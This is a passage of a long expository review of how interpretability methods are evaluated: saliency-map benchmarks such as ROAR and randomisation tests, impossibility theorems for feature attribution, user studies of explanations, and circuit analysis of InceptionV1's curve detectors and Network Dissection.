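| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random order | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

All three basic methods did worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their figures, guided backpropagation slightly beat the random order when they removed only 10% of the pixels. The two successful methods compute gradient maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the values, and VarGrad takes their variance.

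Some of the poor results came from how researchers handled minus signs. A pixel with a large negative value matters to the output, but an ordinary ranking puts it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values from the three basic methods before ranking the pixels, all three did slightly better than chance. Integrated gradients had also done well or badly on the randomisation test depending on whether the researchers kept the signs.

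Another difficulty is that ROAR evaluates a map using a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its head alone, and a map correctly marks the head. If the tail identifies the species equally well, a new network trained on images without the head can learn from the tail, and its accuracy will hardly fall. The correct map will then get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may miss redundant information until all of it is removed, which is partly why they measure several levels of removal.

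Neighbouring pixels are redundant in much the same way. If a map marks scattered dots, a retrained network can infer the removed pixels from those in between, but it can't do this if the map marks a solid patch. A smooth map may therefore do well on ROAR whether or not it is more accurate. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives some evidence for this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed. The paper suggests that two of the best methods owed their slight lead to smoothness, and its own method caught up once its maps were blurred. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test.

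### Two scores, opposite rankings

The plain gradient passed the randomisation test but did worse than chance on ROAR. Two reasonable scores can even rank the same methods in opposite order, as an invented example shows. An image has four pixels, all equal to 1. A trained network computes the score 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ and ignores the fourth pixel. After a researcher randomises its upper layers, it computes 2x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃, because the lower layers still block the fourth pixel. Method A ranks the pixels by their true weights, while method B ranks them by random noise.

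| | Ranking for the trained network | Ranking after randomisation | Rank correlation | Score lost when the top two pixels are set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 9 out of 10 |
| Method B | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 out of 10 |

A researcher who prefers the method whose map changes most under randomisation will choose B, which is useless. A researcher who compares the methods by deleting pixels will choose A. Method A is correct for both networks, and its two rankings are similar because the networks are similar.

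Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a real case of this kind. They ran an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers. Without retraining the networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron.

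They give two reasons for the conflict. First, SSIM favours noisy maps. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected similarity is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that produced random dots would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may partly explain why they score well. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the lake important. Some networks also have connections that carry activations around a layer, so randomising that layer changes the output only slightly. An accurate map should change little in such cases.

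The second argument is weaker when every weight in the network is random, and even then guided backpropagation maps barely changed. Binder and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since several of them had helped develop LRP and the earlier occlusion test on which they modelled their own. They concede that occlusion produces unnatural images and that the result depends on what replaces the missing region. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the network at all, and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass, as both methods do in the invented example.

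### The disagreement problem

Practitioners have to choose between these methods without an agreed score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

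The interviewees didn't compare the raw values, which different methods express on different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

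One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods included gradient methods, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, and a version of SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. When two methods ranked the 11 most important words in a news article, usually fewer than a tenth of the words held the same position in both rankings. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.001 with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90, but they ranked whole regions of a photograph instead of pixels.

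The feature agreement figures for one dataset, on whether defendants would reoffend, need care because it has only seven features. Any two lists of the top five must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. The pattern of disagreement on this dataset is more informative. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The formulas predict this pattern, since the first two methods measure sensitivity to small changes and the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and does not imply that either pair is wrong.

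Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network itself so that explanation methods agree about it more, and explicitly takes no position on how much explanations are worth. This reduces the conflicts users face, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

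### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and SHAP have often seemed more trustworthy than plain gradients because they provably satisfy desirable conditions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) noted that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR despite meeting such conditions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the conditions can contribute to poor performance.

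Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness, as already described, means that the values add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

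f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x − 4 max(0, x − 0.75)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature the value 1 in both. But near the input, increasing x raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the value 1 cannot tell which model they have. They could tell from the gradient at the input, which is 1 for f and −2 for g.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose that a user wants to know whether increasing a feature will raise or lower the output, and has only the attribution to go by. Let p be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model whose output rises, and q the same chance for the least favourable model whose output falls. Then

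p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies when a user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in the specified way near the input and bend elsewhere, as g does. Networks built from max(0, …) neurons easily meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and the methods work for them.

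The result concerns the worst case, which trained models might never reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they changed the inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method, including the gradient, was close to guessing on images. Simpler methods therefore do not solve the problem in general.

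People use SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, although it was meant to divide credit among features. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more negative result for standard attributions, using very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

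### What a score has to assume

Researchers still use the tests from 2018. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer randomisation test to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because noise would also give low similarity. A version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that cites work from 2025 lists many papers that rely on ROAR and still describes the choice of measure as contentious. Researchers now also make comparisons with a random network outside work on saliency maps, in studies of sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into learned directions) and in the "dead salmon" argument for stricter statistical controls throughout interpretability.

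ImageNet worked as a benchmark for classifiers because researchers agreed that a photograph of a bird should be labeled "bird". Saliency researchers had no such agreement about what a map should show. An "important" pixel could be one that affects the network's output, one that a new network could learn from, or one that accounts for part of the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a black image. These are different quantities, so measuring one more precisely won't settle a dispute about another.

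However, the agreement can be quite narrow. Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis. That person can change the watermark many times and watch the output, without needing a saliency map or a general definition of importance. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 trials would detect a specified effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

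## Explanations tested on people

Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments to test directly whether people can use an explanation, which randomising a network or deleting pixels can't show.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers first choose participants, who may be doctors, students or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Then they choose a task and at least two conditions, which should differ only in the explanation. Some experiments randomly assign each participant to one condition, while others show every participant all the conditions, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour one of them. Many researchers also preregister their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they can't pick a flattering outcome afterwards.

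Several of the possible outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose that a model predicts the price of an apartment. Let m be its prediction, g a participant's guess at that prediction, p the participant's own final estimate of the price, and a the actual price. Then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − p|

prediction error = |a − p|

Suppose the apartment sold for $900,000 and the model predicts $1.2 million. A participant guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, sees the real prediction, and settles on $1.15 million. Her simulation error is $100,000, her deviation from the model is $50,000, and her prediction error is $250,000. She can predict the model fairly well, but she misses the price by a wide margin because she follows the model closely. Appropriate trust would mean a small deviation when the model is right and a large one when it is wrong. Many researchers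 measure trust with a questionnaire instead, but the trust people report may not match their behavior.

### Clear models and odd apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used these measures in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw its output with or without its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, and both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary ones, so differences between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

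People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output much better than the other groups did. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

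The last two apartments in the test were unusual. The researchers had made up one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000 without adding any floor space. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only the output, although one might expect the weight to help them notice the problem. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, when 750 new people did the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

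In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far the model moved each person:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. People shifted their estimates no more toward the predictions of the clear two-feature model than toward those of the opaque eight-feature one. This time, seeing the weights did not detectably harm people's judgments of the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the apartment itself in the earlier experiments, while making a first estimate forced them to look at it.

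The researchers tested this suspicion on another 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With it, the researchers found no significant difference. This fits their suspicion but doesn't establish it, because the warning drew everyone's attention to the unusual combination and might have closed the gap whatever its cause.

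These results come from laypeople making one kind of decision with one linear model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't conclude that transparency is useless. They had themselves discovered that the model overvalued bathrooms by reading its weights, and they used this to design the odd apartments.

### Predicting what a neural network will do

A linear model's weights are the whole model, so the clear versions in these experiments explained the model completely and correctly. Explanations of neural networks leave out most of the network. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five methods of producing such explanations improve simulatability. They define simulatability as a person's ability to predict the model's output, which is a looser definition than Lipton's.

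One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the four explanation methods, LIME fits local linear models, and Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that nearly guarantees the output. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output, and the prototype method shows a similar known case. A composite explanation combined all four.

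This test is easy to design badly. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees the explanation for a test item can read off the answer. The review network was right about 81% of the time, so a participant could ignore it, recognise which reviews were favourable, and still predict its output about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore explained different inputs from the ones they tested, and chose the inputs so that the network was right on half of them.

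The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

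Before seeing explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table gives the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The two columns on the right contain the same 2,166 responses as the two on the left, grouped by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
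|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty results, LIME on census records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. If none of the methods worked, about one result in twenty would still be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence in their favour. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the examples a second time. But Hase and Bansal point out that the intervals are so wide that some of the other methods may well help.

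In one case where the explanations failed, the network rated "a bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The rating became negative when the text was edited to call the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it couldn't be used to predict the rating after the word was removed. Even with explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

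The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. These results don't rule out a connection, but if there is none, people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it helps them.

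### From proxy tasks to real decisions

Outside a laboratory, people rarely need to guess a model's answer, because it is usually on the screen. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) called such guessing a proxy task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, and asked whether its results carry over to real decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim's cheaper evaluations with lay participants depend on such results carrying over.

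Both main experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and made a quarter of them wrong. One type of explanation showed four plates that the simulated AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, but 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar plates. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation. Here 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Participants also trusted that AI more, rating it 3.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.44 for the other.

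Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar plates, but only 48% if it listed ingredients. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either type. Overall, explanations raised scores from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%, compared with 46% for people working without the AI. But the AI alone would have scored 75%.

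Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference between the experiments. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI from it, but someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, they asked 11 people to make the real decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy experiment. Thinking aloud is a standard method for observing users, but it may change what they do, in this case by making them pay more attention to the explanations.

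Only 65 people in the second experiment saw explanations, although Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated both experiments with the same main results. Preference and trust reversed between the experiments, but accuracy did not. The proxy task missed a difference in accuracy that appeared when the AI made mistakes. This is still a problem for studies like Hase and Bansal's, since an explanation that helps people predict a network may not help them decide when to overrule it.

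### Over-trust among data scientists

Specialists might read explanations more critically. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received a model trained on census records like those Hase and Bansal used, along with one of two popular tools, SHAP or a generalised additive model. The second adds up a separate curve for each input and displays the curves.

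The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as careless handling of missing values often does. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed this problem, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump and admitted to not knowing the reason, but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were widely used.

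Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but they were no less likely than the others to call it ready for deployment. Few people in either group voiced suspicions. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

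Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately say what the scores meant in plots that explained a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for plots of the whole model. More experienced respondents tended to read the plots better and to be more cautious about deployment, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis rather than a preregistered one. Respondents were also answering a survey for a gift card, not approving a model they would be accountable for. But the data did contain errors, and anyone who looked critically could see some of them in the plots.

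### How often researchers test explanations on people

Studies like these are unusual. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a large research database. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

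The true share is probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases left out "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment. It would also have missed the apartment experiments, whose 2018 abstract mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7%. A smaller review they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five tested with users, while a third relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably closer to the truth for the best-known research, but that would still leave most explanations untested on people.

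Some of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Others tested students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, a kind of question that Hase and Bansal's results give reason to distrust.

### Useful explanations and true ones

Researchers who want to know how a network works may doubt that more user studies would help, because people can like and trust a false explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias. Kaur's respondents were just as willing to deploy a model when its explanation had the wrong labels. Neural network researchers usually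 say that such explanations lack faithfulness, meaning that they don't match what the network computes.

This objection is strong against measuring satisfaction or trust, but weaker against measuring performance. Misleading explanations should lead people into errors, which an experiment can record if it includes cases where the model fails. But some studies can't test whether explanations are faithful to a model. Buçinca and colleagues had no model, and in the apartment experiments participants saw the model itself as the explanation.

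HCI researchers reply that an explanation needs to be more than true. Suh and colleagues compare it to a signal, which accomplishes nothing unless someone receives and understands it. For example, people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature apartment model had a perfectly faithful explanation. Yet they did worse than the other groups given a model, both at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

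HCI researchers want to know whether an explanation helps a particular person with a particular task, while their critics want to know whether it describes the network correctly. People in industry seem to need to know both. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, found through acquaintances and referrals. Data scientists who worked with neural networks mostly wanted better tools for understanding the mechanism, and several were uneasy about existing ones. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results varied widely between runs. Doctors wanted to know what they could change about a patient, and bank staff wanted to know how to turn a refused loan into an approved one.

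Hong and colleagues also describe interpretability as something people negotiate. Before building a model, data scientists meet domain experts to choose inputs that make sense to both, and later they have to persuade auditors and managers to trust the model. *Gamut* (2019), a study of data scientists using an interactive tool, likewise found that they adapted explanations to their audience and had to balance completeness against simplicity. A test that shows one explanation to one person captures little of this negotiation and adaptation.

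An explanation can help people predict a network's decisions without correctly describing how the network makes them. In an invented example, a bank's network refuses applicants from certain postcodes, where incomes also happen to be low. An explanation that attributes the refusals to low income would let a clerk predict nearly every decision, so it would do very well in a simulation test. But it would mislead an auditor checking whether the bank discriminates by neighbourhood. And if the clerk relied on it to advise an applicant to come back with a higher salary, the network would refuse him again. A user study could detect this problem only if participants acted on the explanation and the researchers checked what the network did next, which would be much the same experiment as testing a claim about the mechanism.

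Suh and colleagues accept that research on mechanisms may not need broad testing on people, because specialists can check the findings directly. They believe such work makes up a small minority of the field. The exemption is justified only if specialists read their own plots and diagrams correctly, which experiments can also test. The people in Kaur's survey had experience with machine learning, but about half of them completely misunderstood the scores on the plots.

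## One image classifier examined by three disciplines

In 2014, Google researchers introduced the image classifier InceptionV1, which many papers call GoogLeNet. Researchers who favour the natural-science standard have traced its weights, benchmark researchers have scored its neurons against labelled photographs, and experimenters have asked people to predict how its neurons will respond.

The network sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. It is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations instead of a single one. If each grid is counted as one neuron, the network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

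### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Olah and colleagues focused mostly on curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. They make a good test case because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edge detectors, and disputed ones, such as detectors for ears or faces. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, so experiments take little effort.

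Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted a long article, *Curve Detectors*, to the ten curve neurons in 3b. They thought some disagreements about neurons arise because "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so they separated four claims: the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany curves; they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture; they have no meaningful second function, unlike polysemantic neurons; and together they cover all orientations.

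*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for such claims. The right-hand column below shows what kind of result would have counted against each one.

| Argument | Result | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves | Images of something else, or of several unrelated things |
| Dataset examples | The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in its orientation | Strong responses to photographs without curves |
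| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a neuron only near its orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Equally strong responses to lines or corners |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | No orderly change from neuron to neuron |
| Implementation | The incoming weights form a procedure for detecting curves | Large weights from features unrelated to curves |
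| Use | Later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Later neurons that have nothing to do with curves |
| Handwritten circuit | Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the originals | Handmade neurons that fail to pick out curves |

Neuroscientists who study vision have long used dataset examples, drawn stimuli and tuning curves. Feature visualization depends on having access to the network's gradients. The researcher starts with random pixels, calculates how each pixel affects the activation a of the chosen neuron, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times:

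new image = old image + step size × ∂a/∂(old image)

Olah and colleagues say that optimizing an image to activate a neuron establishes a causal link, because everything in the final image is there to make the neuron fire more. Photographs alone don't establish this link, because they can contain other things that go along with what the neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most activate the curve neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might conclude that it detects clocks.

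### How well the description fits

Nick Cammarata studied how 3b:379 responds to ordinary photographs by labelling more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images without a curve. The labels agreed well with the activations. Strong activations went with clear curves, while curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values before the max(0, …) step.

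Strong activations are rare, however. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that excite it weakly have no labelled curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each image by how strongly it activated the neuron. If a neuron had an activation of 10 for ninety images and 500 for two, the weak responses would be 45 times as common but would add up to 900, compared with 1,000 for the strong ones. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total activation.

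Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Otherwise, it could be a serious problem for the claim that the neuron has no second function. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images. The team then visualized which neurons in the previous layer had made 3b:379 fire, which revealed subtle curves in many images that he had labelled as having none. That is some evidence for labelling error, but the check isn't independent, because it draws the patterns that the earlier neurons respond to most strongly, and for many of those neurons the patterns are curves and lines. Having a second person label the same images would have helped.

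Drawn curves gave clearer results, raising the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. But barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile. The description "detects curves in this orientation" therefore predicts well which images excite the neuron, but not exactly how much.

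*Zoom In*'s claim that the ten neurons together cover all 360 degrees of orientation also needed correcting, because *Curve Detectors* found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors in the gaps, including ones that were not apparent from single neurons. The family of curve detectors therefore includes more than the ten neurons.

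No one knows why the curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect called combing. It may help the network recognise wheel spokes or fur, or it may be a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector. Combing also appears in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four different network designs, but they described their evidence that the same features form everywhere as anecdotal.

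### Reading and rewriting the weights

The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

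An invented 3 × 3 grid shows how this works:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Centre | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the earlier neuron fires with strength 1 at the three positions marked +2, which form an arch, the later neuron receives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it fires along the centre row instead, the later neuron receives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The grid also predicts that setting the top weight to zero will lower the response to the arch from 6 to 4 and leave the response to the row at 2.

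In the real case, the published grids combine two steps of the network's computation and ignore a max(0, …) operation between them. There are also many small weights whose role nobody understood. Each has little effect, but together they might matter a great deal.

This is why the handwritten circuit is the most demanding of the seven arguments. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, using the ideas they had taken from InceptionV1. When tested on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons approximated the originals, which they should not have done if the neglected small weights were essential. The reconstruction involved about 50,000 weights, but many followed repeated, rotated patterns, so setting them took far fewer separate ideas. It handled variations in colour and texture less well, though the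 original neurons mostly ignore them. The known parts of the circuit are therefore enough to detect drawn curves, but not to reproduce everything the original neurons do.

Another prediction came from how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over several layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons combine them to detect a head facing either way. If this account is right, removing a detector from the right-facing pathway should mainly harm recognition of animals facing right. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk (Olah, 2020), reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck did cause such animals to be misclassified. The removal could easily have had no effect, since another part of the network might have done the same job.

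Olah said his group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole. The 3,000 figure is the researchers' own estimate, and only a few families of neurons have been studied nearly as closely as the curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They argue that most neurons don't need this much work, because a feature visualization and some dataset examples show the basics at a glance.

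### Scoring neurons against a dictionary

A team at MIT first examined scene-recognition networks by sending data to human reviewers on Mechanical Turk. The team then automated the process, as Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* reported. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and their colleagues published the automated version in 2017 as *Network Dissection*.

The method needs a collection of images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled about 63,000 images with roughly 1,200 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, or unit, they find the activation level T that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region M where the activation is at least T. They then compare M with the region L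 that people labelled with the concept:

IoU = (total area in both M and L) / (total area in M or L or both)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Pixels are counted across all images that have labels of the relevant kind. If a unit's marked regions cover 50 pixels, a concept's labels cover 100, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30 / (50 + 100 − 30) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. They then count the different concepts that have at least one detector in a layer.

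The threshold is lenient. In the same example, an overlap of 6 pixels would give 6/144, or about 0.042, so a unit could count as a detector even though 88% of its marked area lay outside the concept. But a high threshold would also exclude good detectors, since a unit that responds only to eyes may overlap poorly with a rough outline of a whole face.

Bau and colleagues ranked several networks by this count. ResNet, a deeper network, ranked first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, the oldest. To test whether single units are a natural object of study, they also rotated the activations of a layer in AlexNet, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units and keeps all the information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. Labelled concepts therefore matched individual units much more often than they matched randomly chosen directions, which gives researchers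 a reason to look at units even if some features are spread across several.

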